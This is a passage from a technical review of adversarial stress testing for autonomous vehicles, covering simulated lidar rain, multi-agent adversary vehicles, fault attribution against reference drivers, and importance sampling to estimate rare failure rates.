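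AST's prediction failures were also more probable than those of random search, even though its rain removed at least as large a share of the vehicle's points. They were more probable because AST's sequences were shorter, and each additional scan multiplies a sequence's probability by another small number.

### How the failure definitions affect the results

A tracking failure occurs when the estimated position of a vehicle is more than 2 metres off or the tracker loses the vehicle. In the single-vehicle test, a prediction failure occurs when the most likely predicted path ends more than 15 metres from where the vehicle went. In the rain tests, all five of the most likely paths have to miss by that much, which makes failures harder to find. Delecki and colleagues also ignore errors that occur without rain.

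When both tracking and prediction failures counted, the methods found only tracking failures. The search ends at the first failure, and bad detections usually disrupt the track before they can produce a bad prediction. Prediction failures appeared only when Delecki and colleagues stopped counting tracking failures. Even then, the attack found none, because a vehicle that the detector never finds has no predicted path. In one scene, the simulated rain that AST chose made a car accelerating straight ahead appear to be turning into the ego vehicle's lane, which could have caused needless hard braking. If tracking failures had also counted, the search might have stopped at a lost track before reaching this error.

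Delecki and colleagues say that manufacturers and policymakers should set the thresholds in practice. A fixed distance is a crude measure of danger, because an error of 2 metres to the side can place a car in the wrong lane, while the same error along the road hardly matters for a car 80 metres ahead. Measuring the effect on driving requires the disturbed system to control a vehicle. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) does this on a 450-metre public street, with a camera-based steering network and a lidar pipeline.

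### When the disturbance model is wrong

AST finds the most probable failures according to its disturbance model, so errors in the model can make it rank failures incorrectly. Lee and colleagues found this in the first tests of ACAS X, where some collisions occurred because a pilot suddenly climbed or dived towards another aircraft. The real system warns pilots of nearby traffic well before it gives an instruction, but the pilot model left out the effect of these warnings. The search therefore overestimated the chance of such manoeuvres.

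The assumption that points disappear independently is a more serious problem than a wrong estimate of how often they disappear. In the single-vehicle test, if the true chance of losing a point were 1 percent instead of 10, each additional lost point would divide the probability by 99, but the failure with the fewest lost points would still rank first. At 10 percent, assuming independence makes the loss of 15 particular points about 2 × 10¹⁴ times less probable than losing none of them. Spray from a wheel could hide the whole front of a car at once, and a search that treats this as 15 independent losses would rank it far too low.

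A model can also leave out a disturbance. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) simulates rain in lidar by removing random points and shifting others, without LISA's false reflections. A search with that model could never find a failure caused by a reflection from a raindrop, however common such failures are. LISA includes these reflections, but Delecki and colleagues mention no term for how often each rain rate occurs, which matters because a failure that is probable during a downpour may still be rare over a year of driving.

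Warner and colleagues avoid measuring real sensor noise by treating their noise model as an upper limit on it. They add random errors to the perceived position of the nearest vehicle, and these errors grow with distance, as a safety specification might allow. At 50 metres, the error along the road has a standard deviation of 2 metres. They argue that a sensor that meets the specification should be at least as safe as the simulation suggests. This is reasonable if smaller errors are always safer and real errors behave like the simulated ones. But the model draws each error independently, so its errors tend to cancel out over time, unlike those of a badly aligned sensor, which makes the same error in every reading.

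### Camera-based and end-to-end systems

*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) applied AST to camera images before the lidar tests. It tested a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft from images of 8 by 16 pixels. At each step, the adversary chose only the largest permitted change to a pixel and the direction in which to push the steering. A verification program then used the network's weights to calculate the most damaging image within that limit. This reduces 128 choices, one for each pixel, to a single choice, but the method no longer treats the network as a black box because it needs the weights.

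In 400 ordinary simulations, the aircraft was never more than about a metre from the centreline after 20 seconds. The adversary drove it more than 10 metres off with pixel changes of at most 3.5 percent of the brightness range. One sequence steered the aircraft right, then sharply left. Random image noise of the same size never moved it more than 5 metres. The failures occurred when the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between its painted dashes.

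The likelihood term is a weak safeguard. Julian and colleagues calculate the probability only from the size of the largest pixel change, so a pattern designed to fool the network gets the same probability as random noise of the same size. Their results also show that the search doesn't always find the most probable failure. With two actions available per step, tree search found a sequence with a log-likelihood of −148. With six actions, including the same two, it found only one of −250, although the more probable sequence was still available.

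Warner and colleagues' truck test shows the same problem in a much newer system. The planner had no collisions in 2,000 random simulations of another vehicle cutting in ahead of it. AST caused collisions in 94.6 percent of 300 episodes, with an average log-probability of −2,870. A diffusion model trained to sample failures caused collisions in only 3.1 percent, but they were more probable, with an average of −1,491. AST had added errors in a direction that didn't help cause the collision. AST can therefore find failures in a reliable planner quickly, but they aren't necessarily the most probable ones.

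The truck test disturbs the positions that the planner receives and skips the detector. Delecki and colleagues suggest testing end-to-end perception and prediction next, to compare it with separate modules. An extension by Lee and colleagues would suit this comparison because it runs two systems with the same seeds and rewards the adversary when only one fails. This steers the search away from scenes that neither system could handle.

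A search limited to perception errors could miss most crashes in end-to-end driving. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* found that the planner DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle before 95.9 percent of simulated collisions. The share ranged from 89.3 to 97.8 percent under stricter and looser definitions of detection. A planner can therefore hit a vehicle it has detected, and an adversary can provoke this failure by controlling that vehicle. The tests used dangerous traffic and left the sensor data undisturbed, so they don't show how rain would affect DiffusionDrive.

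## Adversaries that control the other vehicles

An adversary that drives another car and is rewarded only for crashes learns to steer straight into the ego vehicle, because ramming works against almost any driver. Wachi (2019), in *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained such an adversary in a driving simulator. The ego vehicle failed in 98 percent of episodes, and so did the adversary. Results like these don't help an engineer improve a driving policy. The adversary needs an incentive to drive sensibly, and the tester needs a rule for deciding which of the remaining crashes count against the ego vehicle.

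### A game in which only the adversaries learn

Wachi models the traffic as a Markov game, which extends reinforcement learning to several agents in one environment. At every time step, each vehicle receives an observation and chooses an action. The current state and all the actions together determine the next state, possibly with some randomness. Each learning vehicle i receives its own reward, r_i, and tries to maximise

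R_i = r_i(0) + γ r_i(1) + γ² r_i(2) + …

The discount factor γ is 0.95 in Wachi's tests, so a reward counts 5 percent less for every step it is delayed.

The ego vehicle is the only player that doesn't learn. It follows fixed rules, such as stopping at a red light, and has no reward. With only one adversary, the game is therefore an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the ego vehicle is part of the environment. If there are several, each adversary's environment changes as the others learn.

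Wachi trains the adversaries with an algorithm called MADDPG. Each adversary's policy uses only its own observations, but during training a second network estimates future rewards from the observations and actions of every vehicle, including the ego vehicle. This requires more access than a strict black-box test allows. Wachi doesn't consider that a restriction, because he expects the developers of the driving rules to run the test.

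### Dividing the credit for a failure

Wachi's method, FailMaker, gives every adversary a destination of its own. The adversary earns a personal reward, r̂, for getting there quickly and without a collision, and its total reward is

r = r̂ + α × r̄

where r̄ is the adversarial reward for the ego vehicle's failure and α sets its weight. An adversary that rams the ego vehicle gains r̄ but loses much of r̂. The balance depends on α, since ramming pays again if α is large enough.

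When several adversaries share the road, some may have nothing to do with the failure, and a reward would only reinforce irrelevant behaviour. FailMaker therefore re-runs each failed episode with fewer vehicles:

1. It runs the ego vehicle with one adversary at a time. An adversary that makes the ego vehicle fail on its own is a class 1 contributor.
2. It runs the ego vehicle with pairs of the remaining adversaries. If the ego vehicle fails, both are class 2 contributors.
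3. It continues with larger groups, up to a chosen size K.

With ten adversaries, this takes 10 re-runs for single vehicles and up to 45 for pairs. Wachi recommends a small K and argues that this loses little because only a few cars usually interact in an accident. *KG-ASG* (2026) also divides the credit between a primary adversary and supporting ones.

The adversarial reward arrives only once, at the end of the episode, and does not show which of the adversary's actions mattered. FailMaker spreads it over the time steps according to the distance d between the adversary and the ego vehicle, using the weight

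g = exp(−β × d)

The main contributor receives a total reward of 1, divided among the steps in proportion to g. If β is 2 and the distances in a three-step episode are 1, 0.5 and 0.1, the steps receive 0.10, 0.28 and 0.62. Other contributors receive rewards on the same scale, reduced by 10 percent for each higher class. Distance is a crude measure of influence, because an adversary that blocks a lane far ahead may cause the crash without coming close. Wachi suggests time to collision as an alternative.

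The last part of FailMaker deals with rare failures. Reinforcement learning usually stores past experience in one replay buffer and draws random samples from it, so if the ego vehicle seldom fails, nearly all the samples come from episodes in which the adversaries did not make it fail. FailMaker stores the ego vehicle's successes and failures separately. In Wachi's simpler test, failures made up half of each training batch for the first 2,500 episodes and three quarters after that.

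### FailMaker's results

Wachi first tested FailMaker in a simple two-dimensional world, where the ego vehicle heads for a goal and keeps its distance from others. The ego vehicle failed in 95.6 percent of episodes with one adversary and 99.2 percent with three. The driving test used a two-lane, one-way coastal road in AirSim, a 3D simulator. The ego vehicle followed a path recorded from a human driver and moved away from any vehicle that came too close. The adversaries followed the same path and received a personal reward for speed and for staying near the path. The table shows failure rates in percent over 1,000 episodes.

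| Adversary's training | One adversary: ego vehicle | One adversary: adversary | Two adversaries: ego vehicle | Two adversaries: each adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal reward only | 3.4 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 3.0, 2.0 |
| Adversarial reward only | 98.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 98.1, 98.2 |
| Both rewards | 5.4 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 2.5, 2.9 |
| Both, with separate buffers | 8.1 | 2.6 | 8.5 | 3.6, 3.1 |
| Both, with reward spreading | 42.3 | 1.8 | 56.7 | 1.7, 2.1 |
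| Both, with spreading and contributor search | 65.6 | 2.0 | 69.2 | 3.1, 3.3 |
| Complete FailMaker | 78.1 | 2.8 | 84.5 | 3.2, 3.4 |

Adding the two rewards together stopped the ramming but left the ego vehicle almost as safe as in ordinary traffic. Spreading the adversarial reward over time made the largest difference. Separate buffers had little effect alone, but in the test with one adversary they added 12.5 points when combined with the other techniques.

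The contributor search raised the rate by 23 points in the same test, which is odd because there were no other adversaries to rule out. The re-run could at most discard failures that happened by chance. Wachi gives only one rate for each method, so some of the gain may be due to variation between training runs.

A collision between the two vehicles presumably counts as a failure for both, so the adversary's low failure rate means that at most 2.8 percent of episodes can have ended in one. In its other failures, the ego vehicle must have hit something else or arrived very late, which the adversaries also tried to cause. In Wachi's example, it hits a rock while the adversary drives on undamaged. A rule-based driver that moves away from its nearest neighbour is probably easy to push off the road, so a more capable policy would be a harder test for the adversary.

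The personal reward therefore also discourages collisions that are the ego vehicle's fault. If the adversary brakes for a good reason and the ego vehicle runs into it from behind, the adversary still loses reward. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Srinivasan, Paras and Bera, 2025) rewards such collisions. Its adversary earns 1 if only the ego vehicle crashes, 0.5 if both crash and −1 if only the adversary does. But the adversary can then reliably earn 0.5 by ramming the ego vehicle. If failed attempts earn nothing, trying to make the ego vehicle crash alone is better than ramming only when it succeeds more than half of the time.

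### Keeping the traffic plausible

A tester can also limit what the adversary is able to do. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Collide*, took an early step in this direction with an adversary that only sets up the encounter. It chooses a cyclist's starting position, heading and trigger distance, which is how close the ego vehicle must come before the cyclist sets off. The heading depends on the chosen position, and the trigger distance on both. The reward has three terms:

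- minus the distance between the cyclist and the ego vehicle
- plus 10 for a collision
- minus 20 if the cyclist starts within 3 metres of the ego vehicle's route

The penalty for placing the cyclist in the ego vehicle's path is larger than the bonus for a collision, so the adversary gains nothing by placing it there. A collision from that position scores below −10, which is worse than the −9 for missing by 9 metres from an acceptable starting point.

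Ding and colleagues trained the adversary in CARLA on ten routes, at target speeds from 20 to 50 kilometres per hour, and tested it on four. The adversary placed the cyclist on the left of the junction before left turns and on the right before right turns. It caused more collisions than random sampling or human-designed scenarios. However, the ego vehicle was a simple path follower. If it never brakes for obstacles, the collisions show only that the adversary timed the encounter well. The adversary represents each choice with a single bell curve, so it settles on one side of the route even when a cyclist on either side would cause a crash.

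A cyclist kept at a minimum distance from the route can still behave unrealistically. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (2021) introduced STRIVE, which uses a neural network trained on traffic data to model how vehicles normally move. The network represents each vehicle's path as a short list of numbers. Starting from a recorded scene, the search changes these numbers until another vehicle collides with the ego vehicle, and uses the network's estimate of plausibility to keep the paths close to normal traffic. The likelihood reward in adaptive stress testing has much the same purpose.

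STRIVE plans the other vehicles' paths in advance. Pal, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles*, built an adversary that responds to the ego vehicle as the simulation runs. It uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic paths by removing the noise in small steps. At the later steps, the software also pushes the adversary's path towards a lower "energy", a number that falls as the path comes closer to the manoeuvre the tester wants. In the ideal case, the model then draws paths with a probability proportional to

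q(path) × exp(−β × E(path))

where q is the path's probability in normal traffic, E its energy and β the strength of the push. A strange path needs a very low energy to be chosen, and a normal one can have a higher energy.

For a cut-in, the energy is the average squared distance between the adversary and the centre of the ego vehicle's lane. For braking, the energy increases when the adversary travels further than a gradually slowing vehicle would. The software can also combine the two, for example by having the adversary brake until the gap is small and then cut in.

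At intersections, the energy depends on the time to collision. Using the time to collision directly tends to send the adversary toward the ego vehicle's current position, which leaves the ego vehicle no time to react. Pal and colleagues therefore compare the adversary's position at step k with the ego vehicle's at step k + ℓ. The adversary aims to reach a point ℓ steps before the ego vehicle does, which gives the ego vehicle some time to respond.

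They tested two planners on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded driving, in 25 scenes with the combined cut-in and braking. The planners were Diffusion Planner, an existing system, and SSDS-DP, their own variant of it.

| Planner | Score without adversary | Score with adversary | At-fault collisions without | At-fault collisions with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner | 80.5 | 67.3 | 4% | 23% |
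| SSDS-DP | 84.7 | 54.0 | 4% | 26% |

SSDS-DP scored higher in ordinary traffic but lost 31 points against the adversary, compared with 13 for Diffusion Planner. Pal and colleagues conclude that a higher benchmark score doesn't guarantee robustness. The collision rates differ by less than one scene in 25, so most of the gap in scores must come from other parts of the score. For instance, SSDS-DP kept a safe time to collision in 70 percent of cases and Diffusion Planner in 87 percent.

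The comparison has other weaknesses. Pal and colleagues selected the scenes by hand from a set of 1,118, using criteria fixed in advance, and acknowledge that some bias may remain. It is also unclear whether SSDS-DP is the better planner in ordinary traffic, because each planner won three of the six wider benchmark comparisons between them.

Both planners only braked and never tried to steer around the adversary. Braking didn't help at intersections, where a vehicle was about to cross their path.

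### Leaving the ego vehicle a way out

*From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a path can be natural for the other driver and still leave the ego vehicle no escape. *FREA* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by restricting the adversary using the ego vehicle's "largest feasible region", the set of states from which the ego vehicle can still avoid a collision. The adversary produces many near misses while leaving the ego vehicle a way to escape.

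*SaFeR* (2026) defines this region through the worst moment in the best possible future:

V(s) = min over driving policies of [max over future steps of h]

If h is 1 whenever the vehicles are closer than a set safety distance and 0 otherwise, the region consists of the states where V is 0. Finding the minimum would require trying every possible driving policy, but the ego vehicle normally follows one fixed policy in a test. The region estimated from its drives is therefore only part of the true one, as *SaFeR* acknowledges. A state may look hopeless because the tested policy always crashes there, even though a better driver would avoid the crash. If the adversary avoids that state, the test misses a weakness it should find.

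*ScenePilot* (2026) estimates separately whether a scenario is physically solvable and whether the tested policy can handle it, then looks for solvable scenarios that the policy fails. When the adversary comes close to making a crash inevitable, the method prioritises restoring a way to avoid it. It also varies how close to that point the adversary may go, so that it does not collect only the most extreme manoeuvres.

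Mei and colleagues demonstrate that a scenario is solvable instead of calculating it. For each recorded scene, a traffic prediction network generates 32 paths for another vehicle, and a rule-based expert drives the ego vehicle against each one. The scenario counts as solvable if the expert completes at least 85 percent of its route without a collision. The expert is given every other vehicle's future path, so some scenarios that it solves may be impossible for a driver that has to predict those paths. It can brake, follow its lane or accelerate away from a car behind it, but it doesn't swerve, so it may also fail in scenarios that a better driver would survive.

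Pairs of solvable and unsolvable paths serve as training data for the network. In a method called direct preference optimisation, training minimises the loss

−log σ(β × [log(G(w)/G₀(w)) − log(G(l)/G₀(l))])

G(w) and G(l) are the probabilities that the network gives to the solvable and the unsolvable path. G₀ is the same network before this training, and σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the solvable path becomes more probable relative to the unsolvable one.

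Mei and colleagues used 480 scenes from Waymo's public driving data. The number of unsolvable paths fell from 606 to 20, while the average shortest time to collision stayed at about 0.58 seconds, so the scenarios remained about as dangerous. Before the change, 4 percent of the paths were unsolvable, but the adversary may have chosen them more often than that because it picks the path most likely to cause a collision.

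The method aims to train a driving policy, so the ego vehicle learns too. Another network predicts how likely the current policy is to succeed in each scenario, based partly on the policy's actions in 149 standard traffic situations. Training then favours scenarios where the policy is likely to fail. The table gives crash rates in percent for policies trained in different ways.

| Training scenarios | Normal traffic | Adversarial traffic |
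|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.65 | 40.31 |
| Ordinary adversary | 15.95 | 35.77 |
| Adversary tuned for solvable scenarios | 14.79 | 33.27 |
| Tuned adversary and selection by predicted success | 11.80 | 31.37 |

The complete method brought the crash rate in normal traffic below 16 percent after about 564,000 training steps, compared with 950,000 for the ordinary adversary. Solvability alone helped less, lowering the crash rate in normal traffic by 1.2 percentage points, which is less than the standard deviation of 2.6 points between training runs. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lamarck's Driving School*, argue that realism, difficulty and risk are all unreliable guides to a scenario's training value. They instead select scenarios by how well the policy drives after training on them.

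*PCASim* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also trains both sides, but one after the other. A user describes a traffic situation in words, and a language model turns it into a simulation using similar examples from recorded urban traffic. Reinforcement learning then trains the adversary vehicle. Its policy is frozen while the ego vehicle learns to avoid it, and the successful escapes become new examples.

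| Ego vehicle's manoeuvre | Collision rate before its training | Collision rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | 72.7% | 46.1% |
| Changing lane | 57.1% | 24.2% |
| Going straight | 73.3% | 46.6% |
| Turning | 80.0% | 42.8% |

The average fell by about 31 percentage points, which suggests that at least that many of the original collisions were avoidable. The ego vehicle may have learned too little to avoid the remaining 40 percent, or they may have been unavoidable. The second explanation is plausible because the scenarios include a car following half a metre behind the ego vehicle and another cutting in from 1.2 metres to the side.

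### Which collisions are the agent's fault

How many failures count as useful depends on which driver or system the tester compares the ego vehicle with. Humeniuk and colleagues' safe-distance rule covers only the adversary's conduct, which is easier to check than what the ego vehicle could have done. But a careful driver can often avoid a collision that somebody else started, so the adversary's conduct alone doesn't show whether a failure is useful.

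*Teach-to-Crash* (2026) looks at the ego vehicle's alternatives in the last two seconds before impact. A collision is avoidable if, at any sampled moment, the car has at least 5 metres of free space to the side or more clear road ahead than

v²/(2a) + 1.5 metres

where v is its speed and a is a braking deceleration of 6.5 metres per second squared. At 50 kilometres per hour, this distance is about 16 metres. The formula includes no reaction time, and a delay of one second would add another 14 metres. The rule for free space is also lenient, because 5 metres of empty road just before impact is no use to a car that can't get there in time. On the other hand, a driver who approached a blind junction too fast may have made the decisive mistake more than two seconds earlier. *Teach-to-Crash* calls the result only weak evidence of a weakness that engineers could correct.

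Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, base fault on a legal standard. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, compares a system with a "careful and competent" human driver. After a collision, Xiao and colleagues replay the adversary's path exactly but let a model of such a driver control the ego vehicle's speed. The collision is the tested system's fault if

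the system collides and the reference driver does not.

The main reference model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, brakes gently when it couldn't stop in time if the other car braked hard, and more strongly when a collision is close. It also has a reaction delay. The models used for comparison were a Japanese driver model and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for safe distances.

CARS ranks nearby vehicles by threat at every step and takes control of one once it has ranked highest for five steps in a row. A diffusion model produces that vehicle's path, and reinforcement learning rewards approaching and hitting the ego vehicle. The reward formula in the paper has no term for fault, so the reference driver seems to be used only afterwards, to assess the collisions. The high share of attributable collisions probably comes from rewarding a sustained approach, which gives a careful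 driver time to brake.

The table compares CARS with three other adversaries on scenes from nuScenes. SafeSim also guides a diffusion model, and Bezier-CAT follows geometric rules for intercepting the ego vehicle. The last column is the share of time steps in which the adversary exceeded limits on acceleration or its rate of change.

| Adversary | At fault: Fuzzy Safety Model | At fault: Japanese model | At fault: Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | Unrealistic motion |
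|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% | 36.4% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% | 73.1% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% | 0.04% |

STRIVE's result is the most striking, since its learned traffic model was meant to keep the scenarios realistic. By this measure, an engineer can learn little about the planner from more than nine in ten of its collisions. But the figures are shares of each method's collisions, so they don't show how many attributable collisions each method finds in a given number of runs.

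For CARS, all three reference drivers avoided the collision in 73.8 percent of cases, and none did in 2.2 percent. The drivers disagreed in the remaining 24 percent, so fault there depends on which driver model the tester chooses. Xiao and colleagues recommend reporting this disagreement, because a single failure rate would hide it.

All three reference drivers can only brake, so a crash that the ego vehicle could have avoided by steering counts as unavoidable. This omission is serious because Pal and colleagues' planners never steered to avoid a crash. It may also partly explain why the Fuzzy Safety Model avoided only 57.5 percent of the collisions at roundabouts. The adversary also can't react to the reference driver during the replay. A careful driver who brakes early avoids the adversary's recorded path, but an adversary that could react might have changed course and hit that driver too.

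These technical differences reflect a disagreement about how well an automated car should drive. Under the UN standard, a crash doesn't count as the car's failure if a competent human would also have crashed. Under a test of physical solvability, like *ScenePilot*'s, it counts whenever an escape existed, even if no human could have reacted in time. The UN standard could therefore leave out crashes that a computer is fast enough to avoid, while the physical test could fill the list of failures with cases that call for perfect timing or knowledge of what the other driver will do next.

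### True positions in place of sensor data

Most of these tests bypass perception. In Wachi's driving test, every vehicle receives the true state of the traffic at each step, and he describes the work as testing decisions, not image recognition. STRIVE looks for situations in which the planner misbehaves "even with perfect perception". Srinivasan and colleagues give their ego vehicle the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles as numbers. Zhang and colleagues list the lack of realistic sensors as a limitation of their simulator.

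Such tests are good at isolating planning errors. If the ego vehicle is given another car's exact position and still hits it, a missed detection can't be the cause. Planning errors also matter in systems that use cameras, since DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle before most of its simulated collisions.

But a policy that passes tests when given the other vehicles' true positions may still crash when it depends on a detector. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 7 metres in half a second, so if the detector finds a merging vehicle half a second late, the planner may no longer have room to stop. Using true positions can also affect the judgement of fault, because a reference driver that receives them may avoid a collision that a careful person would not avoid with a truck blocking the view.

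The adversary can't learn to exploit perception either. It gains nothing by driving behind a larger vehicle or approaching from an angle at which the detector often misses cars, because the ego vehicle always has perfect information. Wachi lists adversarial situations that involve perception as future work. Testing them would require the simulator to produce images or laser scans at every step. The tester would also need to record what the detector found before each crash, to tell whether the cause was a missed vehicle or a bad decision.

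## Estimating how often the agent fails

A high fooling rate does not indicate how often the agent fails in use. Warner and colleagues' adversary nearly always made a truck planner crash, but the same planner had no collisions in 2,000 random simulations. To estimate a failure rate from the failures an adversary finds, the tester has to know how often each condition occurs naturally and correct for the adversary's oversampling of dangerous ones.

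### The cost of random testing

Random testing needs no correction, because it draws conditions at their natural frequency and counts the failures. Let ε now stand for a failure rate instead of a failure threshold. As with random tests that all miss a failing region, the probability that N independent episodes all pass is

(1 − ε)^N ≈ e^(−Nε)

An agent that fails at rate ε still has a 37 percent chance of showing no failures in 1/ε episodes. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below ε, the tester needs about 3/ε episodes without a failure. The truck's 2,000 clean runs therefore show, with 95 percent confidence, only that its collision rate in such simulations is below about 0.15 percent.

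Uesato and colleagues give the example of a company that thinks the harm of one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. Its car is worth deploying only if it causes fewer than one accident per 100 million miles, so the company has to drive at least that far to find out. To be 95 percent confident, it would need to drive 300 million miles without an accident.

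Measuring a failure rate takes more episodes than showing that it is below some limit. The typical relative error is about one divided by the square root of the number of failures seen, so an error of 10 percent requires about 100 failures, which takes about 100/ε episodes if the failure rate is ε.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces this cost by favouring dangerous conditions in the tests. If p(x) is the natural frequency of condition x and q(x) is its frequency in the tests, the estimated failure rate after n tests is

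(1/n) × sum of [p(x)/q(x)] × C

where C is 1 if the agent failed and 0 if it didn't. A condition that appears in the tests 100 times as often as in reality counts for a hundredth as much. On average, the estimate equals the true rate for any choice of q, provided that q is above zero wherever the agent can fail.

The choice of q determines how widely the estimates scatter around the true rate. Let f(x) be the probability that the agent fails under condition x. It can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, because chance events during the episode also affect the outcome. Uesato and colleagues prove that the variance is lowest when

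q(x) is proportional to √f(x) × p(x)

Suppose that one road in 1,000 is dangerous, with a 10 percent chance of a crash, and that the chance on every other road is one in a million. The overall crash rate is about 1.01 in 10,000, so random testing needs about 9,900 episodes per crash. The best proposal changes the mix of roads as follows:

| Road | Natural share | Chance of a crash | Share of tests | Weight of a crash |
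|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 0.1% | 10% | 24% | 0.0042 |
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0001% | 76% | 1.32 |

A crash now occurs about once in 42 episodes, so a run of 1,000 produces about 24 crashes, almost all on dangerous roads. Weighting these crashes by 0.0042 gives 24 × 0.0042 / 1,000, which is the correct rate of about 1 in 10,000. Without the weights, the estimate would be the proposal's fooling rate of 2.4 percent, which is more than 200 times too high.

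Choosing roads in proportion to f itself would give exactly the same variance as random testing, even though the tests would use dangerous roads 99 percent of the time and produce a crash in about every tenth episode. Ordinary roads would be so rare in the tests that a crash on one of them would count 101 times, and the possibility of such a crash cancels the whole gain. The square root keeps enough tests on ordinary roads to prevent this.

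Even the best proposal distribution speeds up estimating the failure rate less than it speeds up finding failures. In the example, it produces crashes about 240 times as often as random testing, but the variance of the estimate is only 59 times lower.

### Learning from weaker agents

The formula requires f, which nobody knows in advance. A network could learn f from the agent's past failures, but a good agent has very few. Uesato and colleagues tested a simulated humanoid that fell once in 110,000 episodes after training for fewer than 300,000.

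Uesato and colleagues train their failure probability predictor on earlier, weaker versions of the same agent, which failed far more often. Those versions' episodes were already recorded during training, so no extra data collection is needed. The predictor receives the starting condition, the agent's stage of training, and the amount of random noise in its actions. They leave out data from the beginning of training, when the agent fails very frequently.

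This works if the final agent fails in ways related to those of its predecessors. In the ideal case, the failure probability is a product,

f(x, θ) = g(x) × h(θ)

where g describes how hard a condition is and h how weak a version θ of the agent is. If an early version crashes on the same bends as the final one but 100 times as often, it supplies 100 times as many examples from which to learn g. The predictor may then greatly overestimate how often the final agent crashes, but this does no harm if the factor is the same for every road, because a constant factor cancels out of the proposal. If the final agent has a weakness that no earlier version had, however, the training data contain no trace of it.

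To draw a test, the software picks a random condition at its natural frequency, keeps it with probability √f, and otherwise discards it and picks another. In the road example, it would go through about 760 roads for every one it kept. Only the kept road needs a simulation, and evaluating the predictor on the others takes very little time.

### Results in driving and humanoid control

Uesato and colleagues tested the method on a car in the racing simulator TORCS, which fails if it hits a wall, and on the humanoid, which fails if it falls over. The car drives alone. The starting condition is the shape of the track for the car and a standing pose for the humanoid. The first two rows of the table give the median of five agents.

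| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Episodes for a reliable rate, random testing | 11,000 | about 510,000 |
| Episodes for a reliable rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

In the median case, searching with the predictor found failures in 198 times fewer episodes in driving and 3,100 times fewer in humanoid control. The search draws 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses at random and runs only the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, instead of using the square-root proposal. In theory, the fastest search would repeat a single worst condition, but that would be useless for estimating a failure rate.

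The savings in time are smaller because the predictor needs training. Random testing took 77 hours to find a failure of the humanoid. Testing with the predictor took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train it, so the whole process was about 61 times faster. For the car, it was 27 times faster.

A simpler alternative is to rerun the conditions under which the agent failed during training. On the humanoid, this method took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure. It found none for one of the five agents, because that agent had learned to handle those poses but was still vulnerable to others.

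To estimate the failure rate reliably, the predictor needed 14 times fewer episodes than random testing in driving and 34 times fewer in humanoid control. Estimates counted as reliable when 95 percent of repeated evaluations came within a factor of three of the true rate, which is accurate enough to separate good agents from bad ones. Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in its training. Random testing recorded no failures for 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The predictor's estimates led to a version that was more than three times as robust. This was not the last version, because the failure rate did not fall steadily during training.

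These rates apply only to the distribution the conditions are drawn from. The tracks come from a random generator, and the car's failure rate would change if sharp bends were more common than they are in that generator's tracks.

### Failures that the predictor overlooks

Suppose another 1 in 1,000 roads is just as dangerous, perhaps because a type of junction confuses only the final agent, but the predictor gives it the same one-in-a-million chance of a crash as an ordinary road. The true crash rate is then about 2 in 10,000. The tests include one of these overlooked roads only once in about 1,300 episodes, and a crash on one only once in about 13,000.

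A tester who runs 1,000 episodes has a 93 percent chance of seeing no crash on the overlooked road, in which case the estimate will be about 1 in 10,000, half the true rate. In most of the remaining cases, the tester sees one crash there, which has a weight of 1.32 in the sum and raises the estimate to about seven times the true rate. The estimate is still correct on average over many evaluations, but hardly any single evaluation comes close to the true rate. If the predictor gave the road a probability of exactly zero, the tests would never include it, and the estimate would stay at half the true rate however many episodes the tester ran.

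Uesato and colleagues argue that their results demonstrate good coverage, meaning that the tests sample all possible failures, because the large weights on any badly undersampled failures would make the variance very large. This is true of the variance over all possible evaluations, but a tester can only calculate the variance of one sample. In the 93 percent of evaluations without a crash on the overlooked road, the sample variance is more than 300 times too low. A tester would usually calculate a crash rate of 1.0 in 10,000 with a standard error of 0.2, although the true rate is five standard errors higher.

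Choi and Glynn (2025) describe the same problem in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*. A poor proposal can produce many failures with moderate weights, and therefore a reassuring sample variance, before it has reached the region where failures are most likely in reality. They show that an estimate from too few samples settles on the probability of a smaller event contained in the one of interest, which in the example is a crash on a road that the predictor recognises as dangerous. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) proves that, for any given tolerance, the sample variance is very likely to signal convergence within a number of tests that does not depend on the problem or the proposal.

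Uesato and colleagues offer stronger evidence than the general argument because they checked their estimates against 5 million random episodes of driving and 20 million of humanoid control. An estimate within a factor of three can still miss up to two thirds of the failure probability, but they found a similar advantage with narrower and wider limits, which makes missing that much less likely. However, this check is possible only when random testing is practical, and the method is meant for agents that fail too rarely for that.

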